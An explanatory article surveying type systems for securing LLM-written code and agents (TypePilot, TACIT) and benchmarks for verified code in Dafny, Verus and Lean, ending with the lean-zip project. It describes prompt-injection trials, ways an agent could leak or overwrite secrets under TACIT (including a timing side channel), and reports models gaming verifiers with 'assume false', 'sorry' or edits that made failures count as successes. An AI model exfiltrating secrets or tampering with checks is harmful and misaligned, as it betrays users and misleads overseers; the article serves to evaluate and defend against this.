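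Sternfeld and colleagues inspected programs from three coding models by hand: Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, CodeLlama 70B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Four tasks were calculations, such as averaging ages or multiplying matrices, with checks for inputs like negative ages and empty matrices. In the other five, the program had to put a user's text into a web page, a command or a web address, where an attacker might insert code. They compared TypePilot with direct generation and with a single prompt that asked for safe, robust code using Scala's types. The totals for the three models are:

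| | Direct generation | Security prompt | TypePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for invalid or unusual input passed, of 30 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Programs fully resistant to injected code, of 15 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Of those 15 programs, compiled and worked fully | 15 | 12 | 13 |

The security prompt helped a little and TypePilot helped much more, especially with Qwen, which passed all ten of its input checks. But TypePilot also let the model review its first attempt, and the study didn't test a review without the instruction to use types, so the types may account for only part of the improvement. TypePilot also beat a method in which the model plans for security before writing code, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the review, because planning is different from looking for faults in a finished program.

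Some of the ratings are doubtful. The researchers rated all three direct versions of the file search as open to command injection, but the one they print passes the name to `find` as a separate argument, without a shell (the program that interprets typed commands). Characters such as `;` therefore have no special effect, and the attack would fail. Also, one of the 14 programs that resisted injection did not compile or work correctly.

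With TypePilot, the model writes its own policy, since it defines which file names are valid. The Scala compiler checks the types automatically, but it would also accept a pattern that allowed every character. The types restrict only the functions where the model uses them, so the rest of the program can still run other commands.

*LLMEffect* (Sen, 2026), a student research abstract for the PLDI programming languages conference, would apply similar rules to every program that calls a language model. It proposes security labels for data sent to the model and a typestate for the text that comes back. A typestate is a type that changes as the program handles a value. A model's answer might start as "unchecked" and become acceptable in a database query only after the program has validated it. The design also sets separate limits on an agent's productive steps and its attempts to recover from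 errors. Sen outlines a Python analyzer but reports no tests. Sen also states that no existing type system captures the security properties of such programs, although a system published three months earlier addresses some of the same problems.

### Types that list what code can use

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, short for Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types, a system built on Scala. Instead of calling tools directly, an agent writes short Scala programs, and TACIT runs only those that the compiler accepts.

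A capability is a value that a program must hold in order to do something, such as the file handle it needs to write to a file. Scala has an experimental feature, capture checking, that records in each value's type which capabilities it can use. If `f` is a file, two small functions have these types:

```
s => s.length      String -> Int
s => f.write(s)    String ->{f} Unit
```

The first function is pure, which means it uses no capabilities. The second uses the capability `f`, so `f` appears in braces in its type. (`Unit` means the function returns no useful value.) The compiler infers these sets of capabilities and rejects a function that uses a capability missing from its declared type.

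TACIT uses this to let an agent process a secret without learning it. When a program reads a protected file, it receives the contents in a wrapper, `Classified[String]`, which agent code cannot open. The wrapper has a method, `map`, that applies a function to the contents and wraps the result:

```
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(s => s.length)      // accepted
key.map(s => f.write(s))    // rejected, because the function uses f
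```

`map` accepts only pure functions. Printing, writing to a file and contacting a server all require capabilities, so a function that does any of them has the wrong type for `map`. If the agent prints the wrapped length, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real value through a separate output. To summarise a secret document, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted model on the user's own machine, and the summary comes back wrapped.

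A sandbox, which limits the files and servers that a program can reach, wouldn't prevent this kind of leak. The agent may have legitimate reasons to read a contract and to contact the company that hosts its model. The harm comes from sending the contract's data to that company.

Capabilities also expire. A program gets access to a directory by writing `requestFileSystem("/data") { ... }`, and the access lasts only for the code inside the braces. If that code returns a function that would read a file later, the compiler rejects it, because the function's type would have to mention a capability that no longer exists outside the braces. The types don't stop the program from asking for a file outside `/data`, but the library stops it with an error at run time.

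Type casts, which resemble TypeScript's type assertions, could remove a capability from a value's type. Agent code therefore has to compile in a safe mode that forbids unchecked casts and Scala's other ways of bypassing type checks. Library authors can still use one of these, the annotation `@assumeSafe`, but Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation says the programmer is responsible for verifying any module marked with it. One of the documentation's examples is a module that lets agents send email only after the user confirms each message.

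### Who sets the limits and how the compiler checks them

With TACIT, the people who run the agent write the policy, which lists the protected files and the permitted directories, commands and servers. They also depend on the library, about 1,000 lines of reusable Scala, to assign the right capability to each operation. The agent must have no way to act except through the library. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's documentation, advises users to switch off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the network, since an agent with an ordinary shell could read the key directly.

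The compiler needs no written proofs or SMT solver. Each function's type lists what the function uses, so the compiler can check one function at a time without tracing data through the whole program. According to *What's in the Box* (2025), capture checking took less than 15% of the compile time for Scala's standard library. Odersky and colleagues report that a typical agent program passes the type checker in under a second. They don't prove that type checking finishes for every Scala program, but code never runs unless the compiler has accepted it. The basic form of capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but safe mode doesn't have one yet.

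Capture sets name individual capabilities, which makes some policies awkward to state. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds classifiers, which let a type allow or exclude a whole kind of capability.

### Tests on agents

To test whether the wrapper keeps secrets, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a small software project with a directory of API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections each. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets, sometimes posing as an administrator. The table shows how many trials leaked a secret into the agent's output:

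| | Trials | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, no wrapper | Either model, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task with an injection | 120 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| User asks for secrets | 11 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Without the wrapper, the result depended on whether the model itself refused, but neither model leaked anything when the wrapper was used. This is the expected result given the design, so the trials mainly show that the implementation works as intended against these attacks.

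The wrapper did not stop the agents from doing useful work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Claude did worse without the wrapper because it sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Agents also performed about as well when they wrote Scala instead of calling tools. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models did between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points better with Scala. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved five fewer with Scala. In the customer service tests, at most 8% of the programs needed another attempt after a compile error, and the agents usually fixed the error in one or two tries.

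The results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections. Only one of 1,926 attacks counted as a success, and it was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another. The researchers compared TACIT with CaMeL, a system that tracks untrusted data while a program runs and restricts agents to a subset of Python. They call the two systems' task completion comparable, but some of the gaps were large. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four areas. On office tasks, it completed 52.9% against CaMeL's 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two were closer in three areas, but in the fourth, travel, TACIT completed 64.3% of tasks against CaMeL's 1.4%.

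The AgentDojo version also seems to relax the rule about pure functions. The listed type of its `sendMoney` operation includes no capability, and according to the agent's instructions, side effects inside `map` run immediately. If the rule is relaxed, the protection came mostly from hiding the injected text from the agent. A program could still take a bank account number from a hidden invoice and pay whoever wrote the invoice.

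### What TACIT lets through

The types record which resources a program uses but not whether it uses them well. An agent with access to a project directory can delete every file in it. An agent that may run an outside command, such as Python, can use it to do things the Scala compiler doesn't check. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and running the whole system in a sandbox.

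Code that can't read a secret may still be able to change it. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's later documentation, warns that an agent can wrap any text of its own and write it over a protected file. One such file is `.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that can log in to a computer, so adding an attacker's key could give the attacker access to the whole machine. Users can forbid writing to protected files, but the default setting allows it.

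The same documentation describes a newer operation that sends wrapped data to a permitted server and wraps the reply, which is useful for logging in to a service with a secret key. But if the people running the agent don't list the permitted servers, the only list that applies is the one in the agent's own program, so the agent could send a secret to any server. Even with a proper list, a permitted server might publish what it receives, and the agent could then download the secret as ordinary text.

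Mistakes in the policy or the library have similar effects. If a password is in a file that nobody marked as protected, the agent receives it as a plain string. Library code can use any feature of Scala or Java, and the compiler assumes its declared types are correct. If an operation contacts a server but its type mistakenly requires no capability, the compiler will treat it as pure and allow it inside `map`.

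Finally, a pure function can reveal information through the time it takes. Suppose an agent runs this:

```
key.map(s => if s.startsWith("a") then countToTenBillion() else 0)
```

The function uses no capabilities, so the compiler accepts it, and the result stays wrapped. But if the agent can tell whether the program took a long time, it learns whether the key starts with "a". A key of 40 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, contains 240 bits, so about 240 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would reveal the whole key. Odersky and colleagues state that their system doesn't cover leaks through timing or through whether a program finishes. A time limit doesn't prevent this, because the agent can observe whether a program reached it. Making every program take the same time would hide the answer, but each would then have to take as long as the slowest.

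## Writing verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean

TACIT's types can stop a program from leaking a secret key, but they don't determine whether the program computes the right answer. To check that, someone has to specify the answer formally, and the checker needs a proof that the code always produces it. Several benchmarks measure how well models do this work. In the usual form of the task, the benchmark supplies the specification and the model writes the code, along with whatever proof the checker requires. (In an ordinary project, somebody has to write the specification first.)

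Most of these benchmarks use Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and Verus adds specifications and proofs to Rust. Both rely on an SMT solver, while Lean requires a written proof.

### Finding the largest element

Suppose the task is to return the largest element of an array. In Dafny, a complete answer looks like this:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
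  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line excludes empty arrays. The first `ensures` line specifies that no element is larger than `m`, and the second specifies that `m` is one of the elements. Without the second, the method could return a huge number that isn't in the array.

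The `invariant` lines are for the solver. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before the first pass through a loop and after every pass. Dafny doesn't run the loop, and the number of passes isn't known in advance, so the invariants must state everything the proof needs about `m` and `i` after the loop. The solver must show that the invariants hold at the start, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the `ensures` lines once the loop has ended. At that point `i` equals the length of the array, so a statement about the elements before position `i` covers the whole array.

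For the second invariant, the obligation for a single pass is:

```
for all arrays a of length n and integers i, m, m′:
  if    1 ≤ i < n
  and   a[k] ≤ m for every k with 0 ≤ k < i
  and   m′ is a[i] if a[i] > m, and m otherwise
  then  a[k] ≤ m′ for every k with 0 ≤ k < i + 1
```

A model that writes the loop correctly but leaves out the invariants has written a correct program, and Dafny rejects it.

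The Verus version has the same structure in Rust syntax. Its loop begins like this:

```
while i < a.len()
    invariant
        1 <= i <= a.len(),
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m,
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m,
    decreases a.len() - i,
```

The `decreases` line gives a quantity that shrinks on every pass, which proves that the loop ends. Dafny infers this quantity here. In Verus, `i` is a machine integer, so the solver also has to show that `i + 1` doesn't overflow. This holds because `i` is less than the array's length, which is a machine integer too.

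Lean programs usually replace the loop with a recursive function. This one takes the first element separately, so nobody can call it on an empty list:

```
def maxOf : Int → List Int → Int
  | x, []      => x
  | x, y :: ys => max x (maxOf y ys)

theorem upper (x : Int) (xs : List Int) :
    ∀ z ∈ x :: xs, z ≤ maxOf x xs := by
  induction xs generalizing x with
  | nil => simp [maxOf]
  | cons y ys ih =>
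    intro z hz
    simp only [maxOf]
    cases hz with
    | head => omega
    | tail _ h => have := ih y z h; omega
```

The theorem corresponds to the first `ensures` line and is proved by induction. The `nil` case covers a list with one element. The `cons` case starts from the assumption (`ih`) that the theorem holds for a list, and proves it for a list with one more element at the front. That element is no larger than the result by the definition of `max`, and `ih` covers the others. The tactic `omega` does the arithmetic. `ih` has much the same role as the loop invariant, but here the author must also say where to use it. A second theorem, proved in a similar way, is needed to show that the result is in the list.

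### How a solver handles "for every"

To check the obligation for a pass of the loop, the solver looks for a counterexample, a position `j` with `a[j]` greater than `m′`. It can use the invariant but must choose which values of `k` to try, which solvers usually do by matching patterns. Because the formula contains `a[j]`, the solver tries `k = j`. If `j` is less than `i`, then `a[j]` is at most `m`, which is at most `m′`. If `j` equals `i`, then `a[j]` is again at most `m′`, because `m′` is at least `a[i]`, so there is no counterexample in either case.

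This doesn't always work. Suppose a solver is given that every element of an array is at most as large as the next one, and must prove that the first is at most as large as the last. Each use of the given fact covers one step along the array, and the length is unknown, so no fixed number of uses is enough for every array. The proof requires induction, which a solver normally doesn't attempt unless the programmer writes a lemma that sets it up. Better heuristics would help in some cases, but no procedure can settle every formula that combines integers, arrays and "for every".

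The same example can also make the solver run forever. Using the fact at position `k` introduces `a[k + 1]`, which matches the pattern, so the solver uses the fact at `k + 1`, and so on. Verifiers therefore set a time limit. A timeout could mean that the program is wrong or that the solver needs a hint, so it is less useful to a model than a counterexample.

A proof is brittle if it depends on the solver happening to try the right things early. Renaming a variable, adding an unrelated lemma or upgrading the solver can change the order of the search and push the proof over the solver's time or resource limit. Correct code can then fail verification. Lean proofs can also break, for instance when a library changes, but they record many of the choices that a solver would have to make again.

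Models can only roughly predict what a solver can prove unaided. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) compared proofs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Verus with those of human experts. The model added a median of 24 lines, while the experts added 9. In one of the model's proofs, 16 lines were unnecessary because Verus could derive the goal from a single library lemma.

### The vericoding benchmark

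In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) named the task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", and assembled 12,504 formal specifications. Some came from existing verification benchmarks, and language models wrote others from programming exercises or library documentation. The group then used models to translate specifications between the three languages.

In the tests, each of nine models received a specification with gaps for the code and the proof. A script searched the answer for known ways of bypassing the checker and then ran the checker. If either step failed, the model received the errors and tried again, with five attempts in most cases.

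| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of the nine | 82% | 44% | 27% |

The bottom row contains the paper's headline figures, and no single model came close to them. The tests also used only specifications that passed a quality check. The Lean figure leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 41.8%. Including those tasks would raise Lean's figure from 27% to about 36%.

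### What the gap between the languages measures

The overall scores for Dafny and Lean average over different mixtures of tasks, and the gap between the two languages varies a great deal by source, so the scores don't show that Dafny is three times as easy for models as Lean. The table shows the share of tasks solved by at least one model on four of the sources. VerifiedCogen is a collection of Verus programs, and Verina is a benchmark from *VERINA* (2025) with 189 tasks written for Lean. The NumPy tasks come from the documentation of a numerical library, and the BigNum tasks involve arithmetic on very large numbers, as in cryptography.

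| Source | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Verina | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| NumPy, second set | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| BigNum | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Models did better in Lean than in Verus on BigNum. The NumPy set makes up a quarter of the Lean tasks. Its specifications are written in a way that was new to Lean, so models had seen few examples. Without that set, Lean's overall score would be about 33%.

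A translated task may also be harder than the original. For example, Dafny's integers are unbounded, but a Verus program must handle overflow. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus is newer than Dafny, with less code available for training, and that the Lean in models' training data is mostly mathematics. People writing Lean see the proof state after every step, but the models received it only five times per task.

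Automation also explains part of the gap. *AutoVerus* (2024) examined a set of 153 verified Dafny programs as a source of proof tasks to translate into Verus. Of these, 67 needed no invariants or other hints, so a model would only have to write correct code to complete them.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, made a fairer comparison. Experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, such as inserting into a red-black tree or finding the maximum flow through a network. The models could revise their answers using the checker's errors. These are the shares of accepted programs that also implemented the requested algorithm:

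| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, best of ten runs of 15 rounds | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Dafny still leads, so the mix of tasks wasn't the only reason for its lead. Whether Verus or Lean comes second depends on the model. The specifications may put Lean at some disadvantage because they avoid the recursive definitions that suit its proofs.

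Gemini's errors differed by language too. In Dafny, it soon stopped making syntax and type errors and spent the remaining rounds on the proof. In Verus, it was still making those errors after 15 rounds. In Lean, it often cited nonexistent lemmas and frequently failed to apply real ones.

### The same Lean tasks with a better set-up

Newer results suggest that Lean's low scores in 2025 had much to do with how the models worked. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks, taken from BigNum, VerifiedCogen and Verina. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in the original study, and GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% in almost the same set-up with its reasoning mode off.

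Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, keep its earlier attempts in the conversation, and search Lean's mathematical library for lemmas. It solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten calls to the model per task, and 95.0% with 50. The nine models of 2025 had together solved about 85% of the tasks from the same three sources in Dafny. These results show that the 27% was far below the limit, but not that Lean has caught up with Dafny, where scores would presumably also rise with a better set-up.

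Extra calls helped most on the BigNum tasks. GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of the 62 after ten calls, 20 after twenty and 42 after thirty, and it finished with 54. Yao suggests that it may have stuck with a poor strategy for a long time before trying a better one. Extra calls helped weaker models much less. GPT-5.4-mini ended up solving 57.0% of all the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 24.6%.

Verina's developers reported a best proof rate of 4.9% in 2025. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, an agent system built at Amazon Web Services on Anthropic's Fable 5. EasyProver resolved all 189 Verina tasks and all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean.

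A task counts as "resolved" if EasyProver proves either that the program meets its specification or that it doesn't. Counting refutations is sensible because some benchmark tasks are faulty. By late 2025, the company Harmonic had proved 160 of the Verina tasks and refuted another 23. But EasyProver's scores don't measure how often it can write verified programs, because the program was fixed in advance and the system wrote only the proof.

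EasyProver's main agent can hand lemmas to sub-agents, each of which starts with an empty context and can create further sub-agents. A sub-agent may try dozens of steps and return only a finished lemma, so its failed attempts don't fill the main agent's context. The hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test the same model with Lean and no sub-agents, so it is unknown how much the sub-agents contribute.

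Because these benchmarks had become too easy, the group built a harder one. An agent wrote solutions to programming exercises in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. Another agent wrote statements about the translated programs. The translation keeps details that a program like `maxOf` leaves out. In the translation, every addition can overflow and every array access can fail, so a proof has to rule out each failure, even one that could never happen. EasyProver had 30 minutes per statement and proved 1,054 of 2,000, or 52.7%. It proved 37.6% of the statements about exercises rated hard. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them and nobody has proved or refuted them.

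### A benchmark with wrong specifications

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a more demanding task in Lean. For each of its 161 short problems, the model must also write the specification from an English description. That specification counts only if it is proved equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The model then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed the whole process for one of the 161 problems.

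*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reran CLEVER with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best agent succeeded on 59 problems under CLEVER's own rules. Most of the remaining failures were due to errors in the benchmark, where 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

In 48 of the 80, the specification was expressed incorrectly in Lean. The most common such mistake, found in 15 references, was writing "and" where the specification needed "if … then". For example, a specification for the largest element might read "the list is not empty, and the result is in the list". No program can satisfy this, because it is false for an empty list whatever the program returns. Twenty-one references were based on a misreading of the English description. Two problems couldn't be completed because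 their proofs would have settled open questions in mathematics, one of them about the Collatz sequence. In another 13, the English description had a second reasonable reading, and CLEVER rejected specifications that followed it.

Sosso and colleagues also let each agent prove its programs against its own specifications, to find out what the agents could do without these obstacles. Excluding four problems with other defects, Claude succeeded on 96.2%, GPT-5.4 on 90.4% and Kimi on 75.2%. These figures are less certain than CLEVER's, because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid. The researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable.

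A wrong specification doesn't always prevent a proof. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed reference specifications, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. This happened more often when the error made the specification too weak. Lean correctly accepted these proofs, but they established something other than what the English description specified.

### Proofs for real systems

Most of these problems are small, but Yang and colleagues built VeruSAGE from 849 proof tasks in eight larger open-source systems, written in Rust and verified with Verus. The systems include an operating system, a memory allocator and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. Each task provides the specification and any code, and the model has to write the proof. Under the classification in *P³* (2026), this is narrower than the tasks in AlgoVeri, which also require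 the model to write code. But the average VeruSAGE task comes with 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks.

An earlier system, RagVerus, used GPT-4o and succeeded on fewer than 20% of its tasks. Those tasks came from four Verus projects, three of which are also in VeruSAGE-Bench. Newer models did far better as general-purpose coding agents that could run Verus as often as they liked:

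| | Proved | Average cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.80 | 3 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.70 | 9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.60 | 7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.70 | 15 minutes |

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from Atmosphere, a system whose code was not yet public when the experiments began. Models also completed 33 proofs in an operating system project that the human experts had not yet finished.

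Repeated access to the checker was essential, since Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof at the first attempt in only 3% of tasks. Yang and colleagues also built a specialised agent that plans each step and passes it to one of 16 or more helpers. The agent raised o4-mini's score from 17% to 41% but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model, did better when it could decide for itself what to read and when to run Verus.

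In 460 of the tasks, the human experts' proofs relied on helper lemmas, and the benchmark leaves the statements of these lemmas in the file, so a model doesn't have to devise them. When the researchers removed the statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%, at an average cost of $52. For the Kubernetes controller, the hardest project, it proved only 41% of such tasks, at $96 each, and on one of them it spent more than $500 before reporting that the solver was "not able to connect the facts".

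Many of the failures on that project involved inductive invariants, which are conditions that, if true before a step of the program, must also be true after it. Suppose a program repeatedly adds `y` to a total, and we want to prove that the total is never negative. Knowing that the total isn't negative now isn't enough, because `y` might be negative. We have to prove the stronger claim that neither the total nor `y` is ever negative. In a large system, finding the right stronger claim can be very hard, and models often tried to prove the original claim directly.

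Programs with many loops are hard for a related reason, since each loop needs its own invariant. VeruSAGE tasks contain very few loops, while the problems in VeriContest, a benchmark of 946 programming-contest problems in Verus, probably contain many. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites GPT-5.5's results from the benchmark's own evaluation. The model wrote correct code from 92.18% of the descriptions, but when it was given correct code and asked for the proof, it succeeded only 13.95% of the time.

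### Answers that pass without proving anything

All of these scores are valid only if the benchmark rejects answers that pass the verifier without proving anything. In Dafny and Verus, a program can contain `assume false`, which makes every later obligation hold trivially, as the condition `false` did in the useless type for `average`. In Lean, a model can write `sorry` or declare the theorem it needs as an axiom. The checks by Bursuc and colleagues reject such answers. Yao's version lists other Lean features that the checks block, including unchecked casts and a marker that replaces a function with outside code.

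A model could also weaken the specification, for example by replacing the last two conditions of `Max` with `ensures true`. Benchmarks prevent this by not letting the model edit the specification. EasyProver's final check also runs a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and accepts only axioms on an approved list.

Such checks are needed in practice. In early runs of the CLEVER study, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, sometimes by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. Sosso and colleagues then had their software restore the original text and tell the model what it had done wrong.

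Copying the specification is harder to rule out. If a specification defines the right answer with a function that can run, a model can call that function instead of writing its own. Dafny and Verus let programmers mark a function as "ghost", so proofs can mention it but the running program can't use it. Bursuc and colleagues used this as a partial remedy.

They also inspected five successful answers for each combination of language and source and found no cheating that their checks had missed, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. A trivial answer to a trivial specification breaks no rules, so no check on the answer would catch the problem.

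In AlgoVeri, a language model reviewed every program that the checker had accepted. The review reduced Gemini 3 Flash's successes in Dafny from 43 to 31 of the 77 tasks, and GPT-5.3 Codex's successes in Lean from 18 to 9. Some of the rejected programs had assumed a contradiction or used `sorry`. Others used a simpler algorithm than the task required, such as merging sets without the shortcut that makes it fast. Those programs satisfy their specifications, which don't mention speed. The reported results don't separate the two groups, so we can't tell from them how often the models cheated.

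Equivalence proofs can also be vacuous. CLEVER requires a proof that a program satisfies the model's specification on all inputs exactly when it satisfies the reference on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either specification, the equivalence holds however different the two are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest that benchmarks compare the specifications input by input, or require a working program for each.

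## A compression library written and proved by agents in Lean

Most of the Lean benchmark tasks are short exercises, but the lean-zip project applied the same methods to practical software. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The library's compression method, DEFLATE, replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes.

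Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO ran the project, which Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving, first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib that passed zlib's existing test suite. It then stated and proved several theorems about that version. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it behaves identically to the first, was unfinished when de Moura wrote. He had not expected such a project to be possible yet, but notes that zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system and has a clear written standard.

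### Proofs as typed values

In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof is a value of that type. Here is a small example:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The proposition is that "p and q" implies "q and p". A proof of an implication is a function that turns a proof of the "if" part into a proof of the "then" part. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of each. The function above takes such a pair, `h`, and returns its halves in the opposite order. The kernel checks that the first half of the result has type `q` and the second has type `p`. If `h.left` came first, the types would not match, and Lean would reject the proof just as it rejects a string passed to a function that takes an integer.

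A proof of a "for every" statement is also a function that takes a value and returns a proof of the statement for that value. The type of its result therefore depends on its argument. Tactics such as `omega` construct these functions automatically.

The kernel sometimes has to compute to compare types. For example, it accepts a proof of `4 = 4` as a proof of `2 + 2 = 4`. It also checks the definition of every new data type, because some self-referring types would let someone prove a contradiction.

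### Why functions have to terminate

Suppose Lean accepted this theorem, whose proof calls itself:

```
theorem anything (p : Prop) : p := anything p
```

A function that never finishes running could still be declared to take any proposition and return a proof of it. The types would match, but the function would never produce a proof. If Lean allowed this, anyone could prove that 0 equals 1.

Lean therefore requires evidence that a recursive function terminates before proofs can use its definition. For `maxOf`, the evidence is that each recursive call receives a shorter list. In harder cases, the programmer has to prove that some quantity shrinks with every call, like the quantity in a Verus `decreases` line. The programmer can avoid this requirement by marking a function as `partial`, but then proofs can't use its definition.

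A decompressor repeats a step until it reads an end marker, and it may take some work to prove that it always reaches the marker or an error. A common shortcut is to give the function "fuel", an extra number that decreases by one at each step. When the fuel runs out, the function stops with an error. The function now obviously terminates, but the author has to prove that the fuel is sufficient for the inputs that matter.

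### Reading the main theorem

With shortened names, the project's main theorem was originally:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : size data < 1 GiB) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `data : ByteArray` | For every sequence of bytes |
| `level : UInt8` | and every compression level from 0 to 255, |
| `small : size data < 1 GiB` | given a proof that the data is smaller than 1 GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes), |
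| `decompress (compress data level)` | compressing the data and decompressing the result |
| `= .ok data` | succeeds and returns exactly the original. |

The library's normal levels run from 0 to 9, so the theorem also covers 246 values outside the normal range. The decompressor can return an error instead of data, and `.ok` excludes that outcome. The size limit comes from the use of fuel. De Moura explains that Claude chose a bound large enough to complete the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it.

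The Lean FRO's June 2026 talk shows a version without the fixed limit. With the same shortened names, it is:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (limit : Nat) (fits : size data ≤ limit) :
    decompress (compress data level) limit = .ok data
```

The caller now chooses the largest output that the decompressor may produce, and the theorem holds whenever the original data fits within that limit. Such a limit can protect against decompression bombs, which are small files that expand until they fill a computer's memory. However, the theorem doesn't establish that the decompressor enforces the limit, because a decompressor that ignored `limit` would also satisfy the theorem.

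Both versions cover only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not damaged downloads, files made by other programs, or files constructed by an attacker.

### A compressor that does nothing

Consider these definitions:

```
compress data level = data
decompress input limit = .ok input
```

They satisfy the June theorem, and Lean can prove it in one step because both sides of the equation evaluate to `.ok data`. But this compressor saves no space, and no other program could read its output as a zlib file. The theorem guarantees that the two functions are compatible with each other but not that they use the zlib format.

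According to de Moura, the project also has round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip, a related file format. Functions that copy their input would satisfy these round-trip statements too. The proofs also cover Huffman coding, which assigns the shorter codes, and CRC32, a checksum. Theorems about these parts can help show that the code follows the real format if they compare the code with an independent definition.

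To prove full agreement, someone would have to write a formal description of the zlib format and prove that the decompressor follows it for every input. De Moura instead relies on the test suite, describing it as "confirming behavioral equivalence" with the C library. That is too strong for a finite set of tests, though they would easily catch a compressor that does nothing. The project also includes bindings that let Lean programs call the C library, so it is easy to compare the two implementations on further files. (A program that uses those bindings runs C code, which the theorem doesn't cover.)

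In *Foundations for Formally Verified Network Protocol Parsers in Lean 4*, Porto and de Melo prove two properties of a parser for MQTT, a messaging protocol. The first is the round trip: writing any message and then parsing the bytes recovers the message. The second is the converse, which they call reconstruction: if the parser accepts some bytes, writing the resulting message gives the same bytes. Reconstruction would be the wrong requirement for zlib, because many different compressed files can represent the same data. It also would not rule out the functions above, because they satisfy it.

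### Making the library faster without losing the proof

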